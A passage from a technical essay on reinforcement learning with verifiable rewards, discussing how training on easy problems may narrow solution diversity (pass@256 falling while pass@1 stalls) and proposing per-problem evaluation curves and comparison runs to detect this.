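*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* offers another explanation, in which easy problems are the cause. In a run of 20 passes through a set of mathematics problems, the share of training spent on problems the model solved at least seven times in eight rose from 16% to 64%. Between the fifth pass and the last, average pass@1 on two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The paper argues that these later updates made the model's solutions less varied without helping it solve anything new.

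One experiment tested this by restricting which problems could update the model. Training only on problems the model failed in all eight rollouts raised pass@256 on difficult benchmarks above its starting value. Training on problems with higher success rates lowered pass@256, and the decline grew with the success rate.

This is one of the few experiments that remove easy problems from a training run, and it supports the claim that practising them narrows what a model can solve. But a group of answers that are all wrong can only teach the model to avoid those answers. Groups that include correct answers also reinforce them, which concentrates probability on a few familiar solutions. The difference may therefore come from the kind of update rather than from conflict between easy and hard problems.

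Rising pass@k doesn't rule out ray interference either. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, pass@16 on the hard problems rose with every mixture, so a developer who tried only one of them would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

### The missing per-problem curves

In describing reinforcement learning, the Nemotron and Composer 2 reports give neither learning curves for individual hard problems nor comparison runs without the easy data. Researchers often can't reconstruct these curves from training logs. Composer 2, for example, trained on each problem only once, so its logs contain a single result per problem.

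Practising a problem repeatedly doesn't help much if each time uses only a few rollouts. In the 120-step runs of Chakma and colleagues, a typical problem came up about seven times, with eight rollouts each time. Of the 218 hard problems that had no successes in at least one of five runs, 116 were solved at least once in a separate test with 128 attempts per problem. With so few rollouts, the training logs can't show whether a solve rate has fallen from 1% to 0.1%, the kind of change ray interference predicts.

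A laboratory could run a separate test by choosing 200 hard training problems and making 256 attempts at each, or 51,200 rollouts in total. The 200-step runs of Cheng, Huang and colleagues used about that many rollouts every six steps, so testing at five points would add only about 16% to the number of rollouts.

A comparison run without the easy problems would take more compute, because it means training a second model. For a short final stage like Tencent's, the team could do the reverse with less compute, by repeating the stage with easy problems added and the practice on hard ones unchanged.
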